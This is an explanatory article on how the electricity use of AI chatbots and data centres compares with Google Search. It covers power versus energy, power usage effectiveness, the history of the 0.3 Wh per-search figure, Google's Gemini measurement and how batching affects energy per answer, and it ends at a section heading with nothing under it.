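# How the electricity use of AI data centres compares with Google Search and other large internet services

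## Power, energy and what a data centre's electricity figure counts

A data centre is a building, or a group of buildings, full of computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. Data centres have run web search, email and video streaming for decades. In the 2020s technology companies began filling them with specialised chips that run artificial intelligence (AI) models and draw much more power than ordinary servers. The public has since taken an interest in how much electricity AI uses, and people often judge it by comparing a chatbot's answer with a Google search, or a new AI data centre with the whole of Google.

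Published electricity figures are hard to compare because some give power, which is a rate, and others give energy, which is an amount. They also differ in what they cover, from a single chip to a whole site, including its cooling.

### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a device uses electricity, measured in watts. Energy is the amount it uses over a period of time, measured in watt-hours (Wh). One watt-hour is one watt sustained for one hour. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) primer *Measuring electricity* gives the example of a 40-watt light bulb, which uses 200 Wh when left on for five hours.

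Larger units go up in steps of a thousand, with the prefixes kilo-, mega-, giga- and tera-. Estimates for a single chatbot answer are often fractions of a watt-hour (Wh). Figures for companies and countries are given in terawatt-hours (TWh), each equal to a trillion Wh.

A year has 8,760 hours, so a site that draws one gigawatt (GW) continuously uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours a year, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). Dividing a yearly total in TWh by 8.76 gives the average draw in GW. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, an average of about 55 GW.

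### Rated capacity and average draw

News reports usually give the size of AI data centres in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts. That number is nearly always a rated capacity, the most power the site is designed to draw. Yearly energy use has to be calculated from the average draw, which is lower.

The research group Epoch AI tracks large AI data centres using satellite images and building permits. The 96 sites in its database have a combined capacity of 19.6 GW, including cooling. At full power all year, they would use about 172 TWh. Epoch AI estimates that such sites typically average 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance, which would reduce the total to about 103–137 TWh.

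"Capacity" can also mean the size of the grid connection, which is larger still. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate that US data centres use only around 50% of the connection capacity they request, because operators want redundancy and room for maintenance. They add that this percentage is not well documented. Their central projection for US data centres in 2030 is 649 TWh, an average draw of 74 GW, which would require 148 GW of grid connections. The gap is temporarily wider at new sites, because they fill with servers gradually and, as the IEA notes, often begin with a larger connection than they need.

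The same gap exists inside each server. Smith and colleagues model a server's average power as a blend of two levels, weighted by how busy the machine is:

average power = (working power × utilisation) + (idle power × (1 − utilisation))

They assume that an idle AI server still draws 20% of its rated power. They also assume a utilisation of 20% by 2030 for servers that answer users' requests and 80% for servers that train new models. If a working server drew its full rated power (a simplification), servers answering requests would average 36% of rated power and training servers 84%.

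These inputs are uncertain. Some industry experts told the Berkeley group that idle power might reach half the rated power in commercial use, while a hardware architect at a chip maker supported the 20% figure. Raising both idle power and the utilisation of request-answering servers to 30% lifts the 2030 projection from 649 to 782 TWh with the same number of machines. Multiplying a capacity in gigawatts by 8.76 gives the terawatt-hours used in a year at constant full power, so it omits the least certain step, which is estimating the average power draw.

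### Where the electricity goes

Electricity enters a data centre from the grid or an on-site power plant. Equipment converts it to the right voltage, losing some as heat, and most of the power then reaches the servers. Batteries and generators provide backup if the supply fails.

Accelerators, chips specialised for AI computation, use the most electricity in an AI server. The most common are graphics processing units (GPUs), mostly from Nvidia, and Google designs its own, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Each server also has a host, with ordinary processors and memory that feed data to the accelerators, and network switches connect the servers. Some machines are left on but idle in case traffic surges or other machines fail. Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat, and the cooling system uses more electricity to remove it.

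For data centres of all kinds, the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* attributes about 60% of electricity use to servers, about 5% to storage and up to 5% to networking. Cooling's share varies most, from about 7% at efficient sites run by the largest technology companies to over 30% at less efficient corporate ones.

For a modern AI site at peak load, Epoch AI has worked out the chain from chip to grid using Nvidia's specifications. Suppose the accelerators draw 1,000 watts:

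- The rest of the server multiplies this by 1.53, giving 1,530 watts.
- Switches and other computing equipment outside the servers multiply it by 1.14, giving about 1,744 watts.
- Cooling, power losses and lighting multiply it by 1.4, giving about 2,440 watts.

By this calculation, the accelerators use about 40% of the site's power. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026), a study of the energy that AI models use on GPUs, puts their share at 50–70%. Much of the difference may be due to cooling. With an overhead factor of 1.09, the figure Google reports for its own sites, Epoch AI's calculation would put the accelerators' share at about 53%.

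### Power usage effectiveness

The last multiplier in that chain is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches its computing equipment. The Green Grid, an industry group, introduced it in 2007. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead.

If a site's computers draw a steady 1 MW, the whole site draws 1.1 MW at a PUE of 1.1 and uses about 9.6 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year. At a PUE of 1.6, it draws 1.6 MW and uses about 14 GWh a year for the same computing work. The site then uses 45% more electricity in total and six times as much for overhead.

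Both values are realistic. Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* reports a PUE of 1.09 across its large data centres over twelve months. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, found an industry average of 1.52, down from 2.50 in 2007. That average counts a small, old server hall the same as a large, new campus. Weighting sites by size lowers it to 1.36, according to Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026). For US facilities with AI equipment, Smith and colleagues model an average of about 1.15. Applying the survey average to a large AI campus will therefore probably give too high an estimate.

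PUE measures the building's efficiency and doesn't show how well the computers use their power. A server that idles all night still counts as computing equipment, so its consumption doesn't worsen the ratio. The metric is also easy to misapply. *ePACT* (2026), a paper on managing the energy of AI services, points out that the divisor covers servers, storage and networking as well as GPUs. Multiplying 1,000 watts measured at the accelerators by a PUE of 1.4 gives 1,400 watts, whereas Epoch AI's full chain gives about 2,440.

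### Training, inference and tokens

Training is the computation that produces a model. Large numbers of accelerators process a huge body of data together, often for weeks, and this takes the same amount of energy whether or not anyone later uses the model.

Inference is the computation a trained model does when somebody uses it. Demand for it varies with people's habits, so operators install enough machines for the busiest hour, and many are underused at quieter times. Smith and colleagues assume, based on market research, that training used about 35% of the power drawn by US AI servers in 2024 and will use roughly 20% by 2030.

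A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, roughly a short word or part of a word. The model processes the tokens of a question largely together and then produces its answer one token at a time, so a long answer uses more energy than a short one. A server normally handles many users' requests at once, in a batch, so the energy of a single request is a share of the server's total and depends on how many other requests are in the batch.

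### Measurement boundaries

A measurement boundary is the list of what an energy figure includes. Two careful measurements of the same service can differ because one covers only the chips and the other also covers cooling. For example, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) puts the median text prompt to Google's assistant, Gemini, at 0.10 Wh for accelerators alone at the most efficient sites, and at 0.24 Wh with hosts, idle machines and overhead included across the fleet.

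Both numbers are valid, but they serve different purposes. An engineer choosing between two models on the same hardware can use the energy figure for the chip alone. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) gives a method for this, but warns that its results are not the energy of a service or a data centre. Estimating how much a chatbot adds to electricity demand requires the wide boundary.

Even estimates with wide boundaries differ in what they count. Elsworth and colleagues leave out training, users' own devices and the internet outside Google's control, and they treat the network inside the data centre as negligible for a text prompt. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) also excludes training and users' devices, but multiplies its estimates by 1.31 to cover what a calculation based on busy machines misses. That factor combines 8% for uneven demand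 over the day, 10% for the data centre's network and 10% for spare capacity. Applying it to Google's 0.24 Wh would count idle machines twice, because Google's figure already includes them.

The measured energy per prompt also depends on test conditions. Elsworth and colleagues cite two benchmark methods that gave about 3,600 and about 580 prompts per kilowatt-hour for the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, or roughly 0.3 Wh and 1.7 Wh per prompt. Some benchmarks run one request at a time to make results comparable, which leaves the accelerator partly idle and raises the measured energy per request.

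### Bottom-up and top-down estimates

The yearly electricity use of a service or an industry can be estimated in two ways. A bottom-up estimate multiplies the energy of one request by the number of requests. If a service answered a billion requests a day at 0.3 Wh each, it would use 300 megawatt-hours a day, or about 0.11 TWh a year, an average draw of 12.5 MW. Companies seldom publish both numbers, and the energy figure they do publish may be unsuitable for this calculation. Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per prompt is a median, which Elsworth and colleagues chose because a minority of very heavy prompts distorts the average. Calculating a total requires the average, because the total includes the energy used by those heavy prompts.

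A top-down estimate starts from electricity meters, chip shipments or installed capacity and never counts a request. Smith and colleagues take the number of servers in operation, multiply by average power, by 8,760 hours and by PUE, and add up the results. (They call this "bottom-up", because it builds a total from individual machines. It belongs with the top-down estimates in the sense used here.)

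Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers estimate a data centre's power from satellite images. They count the visible cooling units and fans, infer how much heat the building can shed, and use that to calculate the power of the computers inside. They believe that 80% of their estimates of a site's computing power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Top-down totals include the electricity used by training, experiments and idle machines, which a count of requests leaves out. A top-down total for AI and a much lower bottom-up total for chatbot answers may therefore both be right. Top-down totals cannot show which service used the electricity.

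### Three comparisons with Google

Whether AI uses more electricity than Google depends on which of three comparisons the speaker has in mind.

A per-request comparison sets the watt-hours used by a chatbot's answer against those used by a web search. Both figures need to count energy use within the same boundary, and the comparison needs to specify the type of answer, because the IEA reports that a long task can take a model hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text reply.

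Comparisons between whole services use TWh a year, a total that depends on both the number of requests and the energy each one uses. A service with energy-intensive requests and few users can consume less than one that uses little energy per request but has billions of users. The IEA has calculated that if simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search in the world, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres consume.

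Comparisons between a company and a data centre campus or fleet are the most likely to mix units, because developers announce sites in gigawatts of capacity while companies report the energy they used in a year. A 1 GW campus that averages 70% of its capacity uses about 6.1 TWh a year, which can be compared with a company's annual total. It is also valid to compare power with power. Epoch AI compares the 19.6 GW capacity of the 96 sites it covers with New York City's peak demand of 11 GW, and even at 60% of capacity the sites would draw more than the city. Google's company total includes YouTube, its cloud business and its own AI models as well as Search, so a campus that matched Google's consumption would use far more than Search does.

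## Electricity used by Google Search

Google Search probably uses between 1 and 2 TWh of electricity a year, excluding the AI-written answers that now appear on many results pages. Google has not published a total for Search. This estimate is the number of searches, for which Google gives only a minimum, multiplied by 0.3 Wh per search, a figure from January 2009.

### What happens in a search

Google does much of the work of search before anybody types a query. Programs called crawlers fetch web pages, and other programs build an index that lists the pages containing each word, like the index of a book. In 2012 Google reported that it had found over 30 trillion web addresses, up from 1 trillion in 2008, and that its servers indexed 20 billion pages a day. It received 100 billion queries a month, or about 3.3 billion a day, so it was indexing roughly six pages for every search.

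Google's search index is too large for a single machine, so many servers search separate parts of it at the same time. Other servers rank the matches and put together the results page. According to Google (2009), a typical search returned results in under 0.2 seconds, and each server involved worked on it for only a few thousandths of a second.

Any energy figure for "a search" is an average, because some queries take more work than others. In TechNewsWorld's *Harvard Physicist Sets Record Straight on Internet Carbon Study*, the analyst Roger Kay says the latest news about Brad Pitt is likely to sit on many servers near the edge of the network, while a search for Cicero's works may have to go much deeper into the network.

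A complete figure for Google's side of a search would include:

- the work of the servers that handle the query
- a share of the crawling and indexing
- a share of the machines that stand idle so that results stay fast at busy times
- a share of cooling and power losses

Searching also uses electricity in the user's phone or computer and in the networks that connect it to the data centre. An estimate of the total footprint of searching should include this electricity. Google's figure for a Gemini prompt excludes it, so a comparison between a prompt and a search should exclude it from both.

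### How the figure of 0.3 Wh arose

On 11 January 2009 the *Sunday Times*, a British newspaper, reported that a typical Google search produced about 7 g of carbon dioxide (CO2), and that two searches produced almost as much as boiling a kettle for a cup of tea. It attributed the claim to Alex Wissner-Gross, a physicist at Harvard University. According to *Green-minded Google Gets Red-faced Over Search Energy Consumption Claims* (Boulton, 2009), the newspaper estimated that boiling the kettle produced about 15 g, and it also asked two other specialists about searches. John Buckley, who ran an environmental consultancy, estimated 1–10 g per search, and Chris Goodall, a writer on climate technology, estimated 7–10 g.

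Google replied on its blog the same day that an average search used 0.3 Wh of energy and emitted 0.2 g of CO2, one thirty-fifth of the newspaper's figure. It said the human body uses 0.3 Wh in about ten seconds. The energy figure covered the servers' work on the query and earlier work such as building the index. Google did not mention idle machines or cooling, and it gave no calculation that an outsider could check.

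Wissner-Gross then told TechNewsWorld, "Our work has nothing to do with Google," and said he had no idea where the kettle example came from. He had studied the web overall and found that visiting a website produced about 20 milligrams of CO2 per second. But he stood by the newspaper's quotation that a Google search has "a definite environmental impact". IEMA's *Google's carbon footprint exposed* (2009) also gives an estimate of 5–10 g per Google search, based on publicly available information.

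The two sides counted different things. According to Cedrec (2009), Wissner-Gross's account of the web's electricity use included servers, networks and "clients", meaning users' own devices. A rough calculation suggests how much the devices could matter. Google's two figures imply 0.67 kg of CO2 per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, 20 milligrams of CO2 per second corresponds to about 108 watts, which is plausible for a desktop computer and screen of the time. Emitting 7 g at 20 milligrams per second would take nearly six minutes of browsing.

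Google also wrote in its post that a personal computer uses more energy during a search than Google does. A 100-watt computer takes about 11 seconds to use 0.3 Wh, Google's figure for one search, so the claim is true if the search includes typing the query and reading the results, but not if it includes only the fifth of a second Google takes to respond.

The two estimates also differed in how they treated spare capacity. Wissner-Gross argued that Google needed many extra machines because it prioritised speed, sending each query to several servers and using the quickest reply. Willison (2009), in *Leo Hickman on the carbon cost of Googling*, took the 7 g to be Google's total emissions divided by the number of searches, and the 0.2 g to cover only the servers processing the query. The second description is slightly too narrow, since Google said its figure included the index.

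### The 2011 disclosure

In September 2011 Google published its total electricity use for the first time, which let outsiders check these claims. *Google Details Electricity Usage of Its Data Centers* (Glanz, 2011) reported that the company drew almost 260 MW continuously, or about 2.3 TWh a year. The total included offices and campuses but not users' devices. In MIT Technology Review's *What It Takes to Power Google*, Jonathan Koomey, a Stanford University researcher who studies the energy use of computing, attributed 80–90% of the total to data centres.

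Google also repeated its figure of 0.3 Wh per search and said that people made over a billion searches a day. Glanz multiplied the two and got an average draw of about 12.5 MW for Search, or roughly 5% of the company's total. The rest went to YouTube, Gmail, advertising and everything else Google ran.

That 5% is probably too low, because "over a billion" searches a day was a minimum. With the 3.3 billion searches a day that Google reported in 2012, Search would have drawn about 41 MW, or 16% of the 2011 total. Google's electricity use had also grown by 2012, so the true share was probably between 5% and 16%. Even at 16%, most of Google's electricity went to something other than answering searches.

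The disclosure also sets an upper limit on the energy of a single search. If Search had used all 260 MW, a billion searches a day would have taken 6.2 Wh each. At the carbon rate implied by Google's post, 7 g of CO2 corresponds to 10.5 Wh, well above that limit. Google also reported emissions of just under 1.5 million tonnes for 2010, which comes to at most about 4 g per search even with YouTube, Gmail and the offices included. So by 2010, at least, 7 g could only be right if it also counted users' devices and networks. Dividing the whole company's emissions by its searches does give several grams, though, so Willison's explanation of the 2009 gap is reasonable.

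In *Google's announcements this week on efficiency, electricity use, and carbon emissions*, Koomey welcomed Google's release of real data on the electricity used by a search, and added that he and a colleague, Evan Mills, had already shown that a search uses less energy than boiling a pot of tea. The 0.3 Wh figure was still Google's own estimate, and it had not changed in two years, which suggests that the company may have repeated the old number instead of recalculating it.

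The amount per user was small. Google put a typical user's share of its electricity at about 180 Wh a month across all its services, equal to 600 searches at 0.3 Wh each. Bruce Nordman of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory told MIT Technology Review that setting a display to sleep a little sooner would save more energy than cutting back on searches.

### Search's electricity use today

Google seldom says how many searches it handles. Search Engine Land's *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year* lists its earlier figures: over a billion a day in 2009, 100 billion a month in 2012 and at least 2 trillion a year in 2016. Google gave no newer figure until March 2025, when it announced "more than 5 trillion" a year, or about 14 billion a day. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Answers Over 5 Trillion Searches Per Year* (2025) traces that number to internal Google data from January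 2025. Think with Google, the company's marketing site, still used it in its review of 2025's search trends.

On the day of Google's announcement, the outside researcher Rand Fishkin published an estimate close to Google's, of 5.9 trillion searches a year. He thought it was a little high because the panel of users behind it over-represented wealthier countries, where people search more.

The number of searches has risen since. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, said that searches grew in the third quarter of 2026 at their fastest yearly rate in five years (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Alphabet says AI investments push Search query growth to fastest pace*). He gave neither the growth rate nor the total.

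At 0.3 Wh each, 5 trillion searches a year use 1.5 TWh, an average draw of about 171 MW. A deliberately low count of 10 billion searches a day gives about 1.1 TWh a year. The table below shows how the total changes with the number of searches and the energy per search. The 0.1 Wh and 1 Wh columns illustrate the totals if the 2009 figure were about three times too high or too low.

| Number of searches | At 0.1 Wh each | At 0.3 Wh each | At 1 Wh each |
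|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion a day | 0.4 TWh a year | 1.1 TWh a year | 3.7 TWh a year |
| 5 trillion a year | 0.5 TWh | 1.5 TWh | 5.0 TWh |
| 5.9 trillion a year | 0.6 TWh | 1.8 TWh | 5.9 TWh |

The result depends much more on the energy per search than on the number of searches. Plausible search counts differ by a factor of 1.6, but nobody outside Google can say with confidence which column has the right energy per search.

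The uncertainty hardly matters for some purposes. A total of 1.5 TWh is about 0.3% of the IEA's figure of 485 TWh for all data centres in 2025. Even the highest number in the table is slightly below the 6.1 TWh that a single 1 GW campus would use in a year at an average of 70% of its capacity.

### Whether 0.3 Wh still holds

The figure is nearly 18 years old, and some changes to search between 2009 and 2026 have raised the energy used per search while others have lowered it.

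A Google search probably uses less electricity today than in 2009, mainly because modern servers do far more computing per watt-hour. The energy used for crawling and indexing is also spread over many more searches. When the fact-checking charity Full Fact researched *How energy intensive is a Google search?* (2019), it found no newer estimate, but Google said its data centres had become more efficient. Yannick Oswald, then researching energy footprints at the University of Leeds, thought any change since 2009 was most likely a decrease.

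Little of the recent saving can have come from cooling and other building overheads. Google's average PUE fell from 1.13 in 2012 to 1.09 now, which reduces total electricity for the same computing by less than 4%. A large fall in energy per search would have to come from the servers and software, and Google has not published a breakdown of how much each has contributed for Search.

However, each search now involves more computation. Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Misinformation by Omission* that the 2009 figure dates from when search engines compared queries and pages by fairly simple methods, such as counting the words they had in common. Search now uses Transformer-based models, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, and these models need more arithmetic than word matching. The web that Google has to crawl has also grown, and people now search with photographs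 through tools such as Google Lens, so the system has to analyse an image before it can look anything up.

There is indirect evidence that a plain search may use less than 0.3 Wh. In August 2025, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, announced that the median Gemini prompt uses 0.24 Wh. If 0.3 Wh were still correct for search, an ordinary search would use more electricity than having a large language model write an answer. That would be surprising, though it is possible because the figure for a search also includes a share of the electricity used for crawling and indexing. The evidence is weak because it compares a median prompt with an average search.

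Researchers still use the 2009 figure of 0.30 Wh per search because neither Google nor independent researchers appear to have published a newer measurement of an ordinary search. *How Hungry is AI?* (2025), for example, estimates that a short query to OpenAI's GPT-4o model used 0.42 Wh and describes this as about 40% more than a Google search. It is therefore comparing a 2025 chatbot with a 2009 search engine. The 0.3 Wh figure gives the right order of magnitude but could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

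### AI Overviews and AI Mode

An ordinary Google search has been harder to define since May 2024, when Google began putting AI Overviews, short answers written by its Gemini models, at the top of results pages in the United States. AI Mode, which followed in 2025, works more like a chatbot, giving a written answer and letting the user ask further questions. Both features still use the search index to find material, so the language model's electricity use is added to that of the search itself.

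Google's AI search features now reach a large part of the world's internet users. AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly users in May 2026 and AI Mode had over 1 billion, according to Pichai (2026) in *I/O 2026*. In July, Pichai (2026) said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Google had combined the two into a single search experience.

These counts don't measure how many answers the models generate. A person counts as a user whether they see one overview in a month or fifty a day. Google has not published what share of searches produce an AI answer or how much electricity each one uses.

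In Scientific American's *What Do Google's AI Answers Cost the Environment?* (2024), a Google spokesperson said that the machine costs of AI answers had fallen 80% since the company first tested them. Two years later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the cost of an AI Mode response was at its lowest since launch. Cheaper answers probably use less electricity, but the cost of running a model also includes the price of the chips, so energy use may not have fallen by the same percentage.

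The same article gives an estimate by Sasha Luccioni's team that generating text takes about 30 times as much energy as extracting it from a source. The estimate compares two kinds of task for an AI model, not AI Overviews with Google's search engine. Multiplying 0.3 Wh by 30 to estimate the energy used by an AI Overview would give 9 Wh, far above what Google reports for a typical Gemini prompt.

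The Gemini figure of 0.24 Wh is the closest published guide to the electricity used by an AI answer in search. At that rate, AI answers on half of 5 trillion searches a year would add 0.6 TWh, and answers on all of them would add 1.2 TWh. If the rest of each search still uses 0.3 Wh, Google Search as a whole would then use up to about 2.7 TWh a year.

The actual addition could be lower or higher. An overview is often shorter than a chatbot's answer, and Google may use a smaller model for it or store answers to common questions. But the model may have to read several web pages first, and the 0.24 Wh is a median, so the average is probably higher. Kanchwala reports in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* that AI Mode queries are about three times as long as traditional searches. The longer question adds little to electricity use, but more complicated questions may also get longer answers. Pichai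 says in *Q4 earnings call* that nearly one in six AI Mode queries uses voice or images, and that many lead to a follow-up question, which requires another answer.

In 2024 Gizmodo gave a much higher estimate of 3 Wh per AI search result, based on the disputed claim that an AI answer uses ten times as much electricity as a search. At that rate, adding an AI answer to all 5 trillion searches a year would use 15 TWh. The IEA's estimate of under 4 TWh for replacing all conventional searches with AI is much closer to the total calculated from Google's own figure.

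AI features may also raise Search's electricity use by leading people to search more often. Pichai said that AI Overviews and AI Mode were both increasing total queries. Abu-Fadel notes that Alphabet's results do not show why people are searching more, or whether AI answers prompt additional searches. If a person asks three questions in AI Mode where one search used to be enough, comparing one answer with one search leaves out two thirds of the electricity used in AI Mode.

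## Electricity used by an ordinary chatbot answer

An ordinary text answer from a large chatbot probably uses about 0.3 Wh of electricity, and most recent figures for short and medium-length exchanges fall between 0.1 and 0.6 Wh. Only Google has published a detailed measurement from a working service, taken in May 2025. The other figures are outside estimates, laboratory benchmarks and a remark in a blog post by OpenAI's chief executive.

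### Figures published in 2026

In 2026, Epoch AI estimated that a free chatbot's reply to a 100-word message takes around 0.6 Wh. This figure includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, which most other figures leave out, so it is not evidence that answers need more electricity than they did in 2025.

In 2026 the IEA also quoted benchmark results for single queries. According to Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?*, these were 0.05 Wh for a medium text query and 0.3 Wh for a large one, counting only the GPUs. GPUs may use as little as half of a large data centre's energy, so Ritchie doubles both numbers for upper values of 0.1 and 0.6 Wh. These amounts are small. According to slides for the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), data centres could generate more text than the world's entire adult population if they used all their current electricity for simple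 text generation.

No company appears to have released a new measurement of its own chatbot in 2026. Earth911's *Your AI carbon footprint*, a guide to the main chatbots, lists Google and OpenAI as the only companies with a published figure per query. Google's *Innovating across our operations and supply chain*, a 2026 web page, still relies on data from May 2024 and May 2025, and according to a footnote, nobody has independently verified the estimates. When OpenAI updated its page *Environmental Impact of AI* (2025) in June 2026, the company still had no published energy benchmarks for "models like GPT-4" and referred readers to an outside estimate, Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025).

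The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather suspected that the two companies' 2025 figures no longer reflected how people use AI, Fast Company Middle East reports. He spent eight weeks in the summer of 2026 recording his own prompts to Claude Code, a programming agent. His doubt is a good reason not to apply the figures to long tasks, but it matters less for short questions with short answers, which the figures describe.

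### From prompt to answer

The server can process the whole prompt at once, in a stage engineers call prefill. It then has to generate the answer one token at a time, in a stage called decoding, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

Decoding usually takes most of the energy. In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) found that including the tokens of a 500-token prompt, or roughly 375 words, changed their median energy estimate by less than 7%. Prompts of many thousands of tokens, such as long documents, have a larger effect.

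Decoding uses electricity largely because the chip has to move so much data. A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, and the chip has to fetch them from memory again for every token it writes. Adolf (2026), in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, gives the example of a model with 70 billion parameters, compressed to 35 gigabytes, all of which the chip reads to produce one token. The chip does about one arithmetic operation per byte while decoding, compared with hundreds or thousands per byte while reading a prompt. It therefore spends most of its decoding time waiting for data, and it draws power while it waits.

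Adolf estimates that these memory reads take about 1.1 joules per token on a data-centre GPU (3,600 joules make a watt-hour). The estimate uses measurements of memory chips from 2017, so it is only a rough guide. For an answer of 500 tokens, the reads alone would use about 0.15 Wh if the machine were serving a single person.

### Sharing a machine among many users

Commercial services avoid most of that energy use by batching. The chip fetches the weights once per step and uses them to produce one token for every conversation in the batch. With 32 conversations, each one's share of the energy for memory reads in Adolf's example falls from 0.15 Wh to about 0.005 Wh. The total saving is smaller than 32-fold because each conversation still needs its own arithmetic and memory space.

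*Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the power used by a whole server, including its processors, memory and fans, as it handled chat requests at different rates. The server had two recent Nvidia GPUs and ran Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. When the rate of new requests rose from one to 16 a second, power rose by only 16%, from 1,185 to 1,375 watts, while output rose from 401 to 1,494 tokens a second. The energy used per token therefore fell by a factor of 3.2.

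They also gave the same server maths problems one at a time. Adolf has worked out the energy per token for the same model on a Mac Studio, a desktop computer, from power and speed measurements that Apple published in October 2026. Together, these results show how much the energy of an answer depends on the way the model runs:

| How the 27-billion-parameter model runs | Energy per token | Energy for 500 tokens |
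|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer, one user | up to 15 joules | up to about 2 Wh |
| Two-GPU server, one request at a time | 30 joules | 4.1 Wh |
| Same server, one new request a second | 3.0 joules | 0.41 Wh |
| Same server, 16 new requests a second | 0.92 joules | 0.13 Wh |

None of these figures includes the electricity used to cool a building. The desktop figure is an upper limit because it assumes peak power throughout. Even so, the comparison suggests that a large server wastes electricity when it answers only one person and becomes very efficient when it answers many at once. Luo and colleagues tested only one server and one fairly small model, so the exact ratios won't hold for every server and model.

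Operators can't enlarge batches without limit. *Where Do the Joules Go?* reports that larger batches cut the GPU energy per token by a factor of three to five, but each user waits longer for the next token. Memory also limits batch size, because the server has to keep a record of every conversation it is handling. For one model with 32 billion parameters, most of the saving came before the batch reached 128 simultaneous conversations, and going from 128 to 512 reduced GPU energy from 0.21 to 0.15 joules per token.

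### Calculating the energy of an answer

The energy of an answer follows from the power of the server and the speed at which it writes:

energy per answer = (server power × PUE ÷ tokens per second) × tokens in the answer

"Tokens per second" means the server's total output for all its users, which can be thousands even when each user sees only a few dozen a second. If power is in watts, the result is in joules, and dividing by 3,600 converts it to watt-hours.

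Oviedo and colleagues, who all work at Microsoft, use this formula with public data on open models. Their inputs for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, give the following calculation:

- A server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs draws at most 10.2 kW. Busy servers average about 70% of their maximum, which is 7.14 kW.
- A PUE of 1.2, near the middle of the range the researchers assume, raises this to 8.57 kW.
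- In one benchmark the server wrote 3,662 tokens a second, so each token took 2.34 joules.
- An answer of 300 tokens, or about 225 words, therefore took 702 joules, or 0.20 Wh.

Another benchmark of the same model on the same type of server reached only 2,050 tokens a second, which puts the answer at 0.35 Wh. Speed also explains most of the difference between models. Mixtral 8x22B, which uses only part of its network for each token, generated over 21,000 tokens a second, so the formula gives about 0.03 Wh for an answer of the same length. DeepSeek-R1 generated 1,300 tokens a second on a ten-GPU server, which works out to 0.67 Wh.

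Because the inputs vary, Oviedo and colleagues ran the calculation 10,000 times with randomly drawn values. The median answer length was 300 tokens, and server power mostly fell between 40% and 90% of the maximum. They also adjusted the speed to the length of the prompt and the answer. For three models with more than 200 billion parameters, which they take to be comparable to leading commercial models, the median was 0.31 Wh per answer. The middle half of the simulated answers used between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh.

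The average is higher than the median because a few long answers use a lot of energy. Oviedo and colleagues calculate that a billion such queries a day would take 0.73 GWh, or 0.73 Wh each. That total includes an extra 31% for uneven demand, networks and spare machines. Without it, the average is about 0.56 Wh, nearly twice the median.

The estimate's main weakness is that nobody outside the companies knows the size of their models, the speed of their servers or the usual length of their answers. The researchers also assume busy, well-run servers, and defend this by comparing their results with measurements. For Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, their median is 0.39 Wh, while two independent groups measured or implied about 0.21 Wh. Some difference is expected because most such measurements count only the GPUs.

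### Google's measurement of Gemini

Google could directly measure quantities that outsiders have to assume. Elsworth and colleagues identified every language model behind the Gemini assistant, including the small supporting models that classify prompts and decide where to send them. They then measured the electricity used by the machines running those models, taking readings from the machines' power supplies over a day or longer, and divided it by the number of prompts. The table breaks down the result for May 2025.

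| Part of the system | Full boundary | Narrow boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 0.14 Wh | 0.10 Wh |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 Wh | not counted |
| Idle machines | 0.02 Wh | not counted |
| Cooling and other overhead | 0.02 Wh | not counted |
| Total | 0.24 Wh | 0.10 Wh |

The narrow boundary is similar to a laboratory benchmark and covers only the tenth of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt. Counting only these sites accounts for 0.04 Wh of the difference between the two totals, and leaving out the parts that benchmarks usually omit accounts for the other 0.10 Wh.

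To calculate Google's "median" energy per prompt, Elsworth and colleagues worked out the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models from lowest to highest, and counted through the prompts in that order to the halfway point. The published figure is the average for the model that served the prompt at that point, rather than the middle value from measurements of individual prompts.

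As a result, the 0.24 Wh figure doesn't reflect how much energy use varies between long and short answers from the same model. It also wouldn't change if the most energy-intensive models used even more, as long as they handled fewer than half of the prompts. Some of the most energy-intensive prompts go to little-used models or involve very many tokens, and Google hasn't published an average that includes them.

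Besides leaving out training, outside networks and users' devices, the measurement has other limits:

- It covers text prompts only, so it excludes requests for pictures and video.
- It counts computers that contain accelerators and their hosts. If Gemini looks something up on the web, the ordinary servers that do the searching appear to fall outside the boundary.
- Google didn't disclose the length of the prompts and answers, the hardware or the mix of models, as Oviedo and colleagues point out. An outsider can't repeat the calculation or apply it to another service.

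These criticisms affect how people can use Google's figure more than they affect its accuracy. It is still the best evidence available for a typical text prompt, because it comes from a service with real users and includes idle machines. Without idle machines, it would be about 0.22 Wh, somewhat lower than Microsoft's median estimate of 0.31 Wh, which also excludes them.

### Figures from OpenAI, Epoch AI and Mistral

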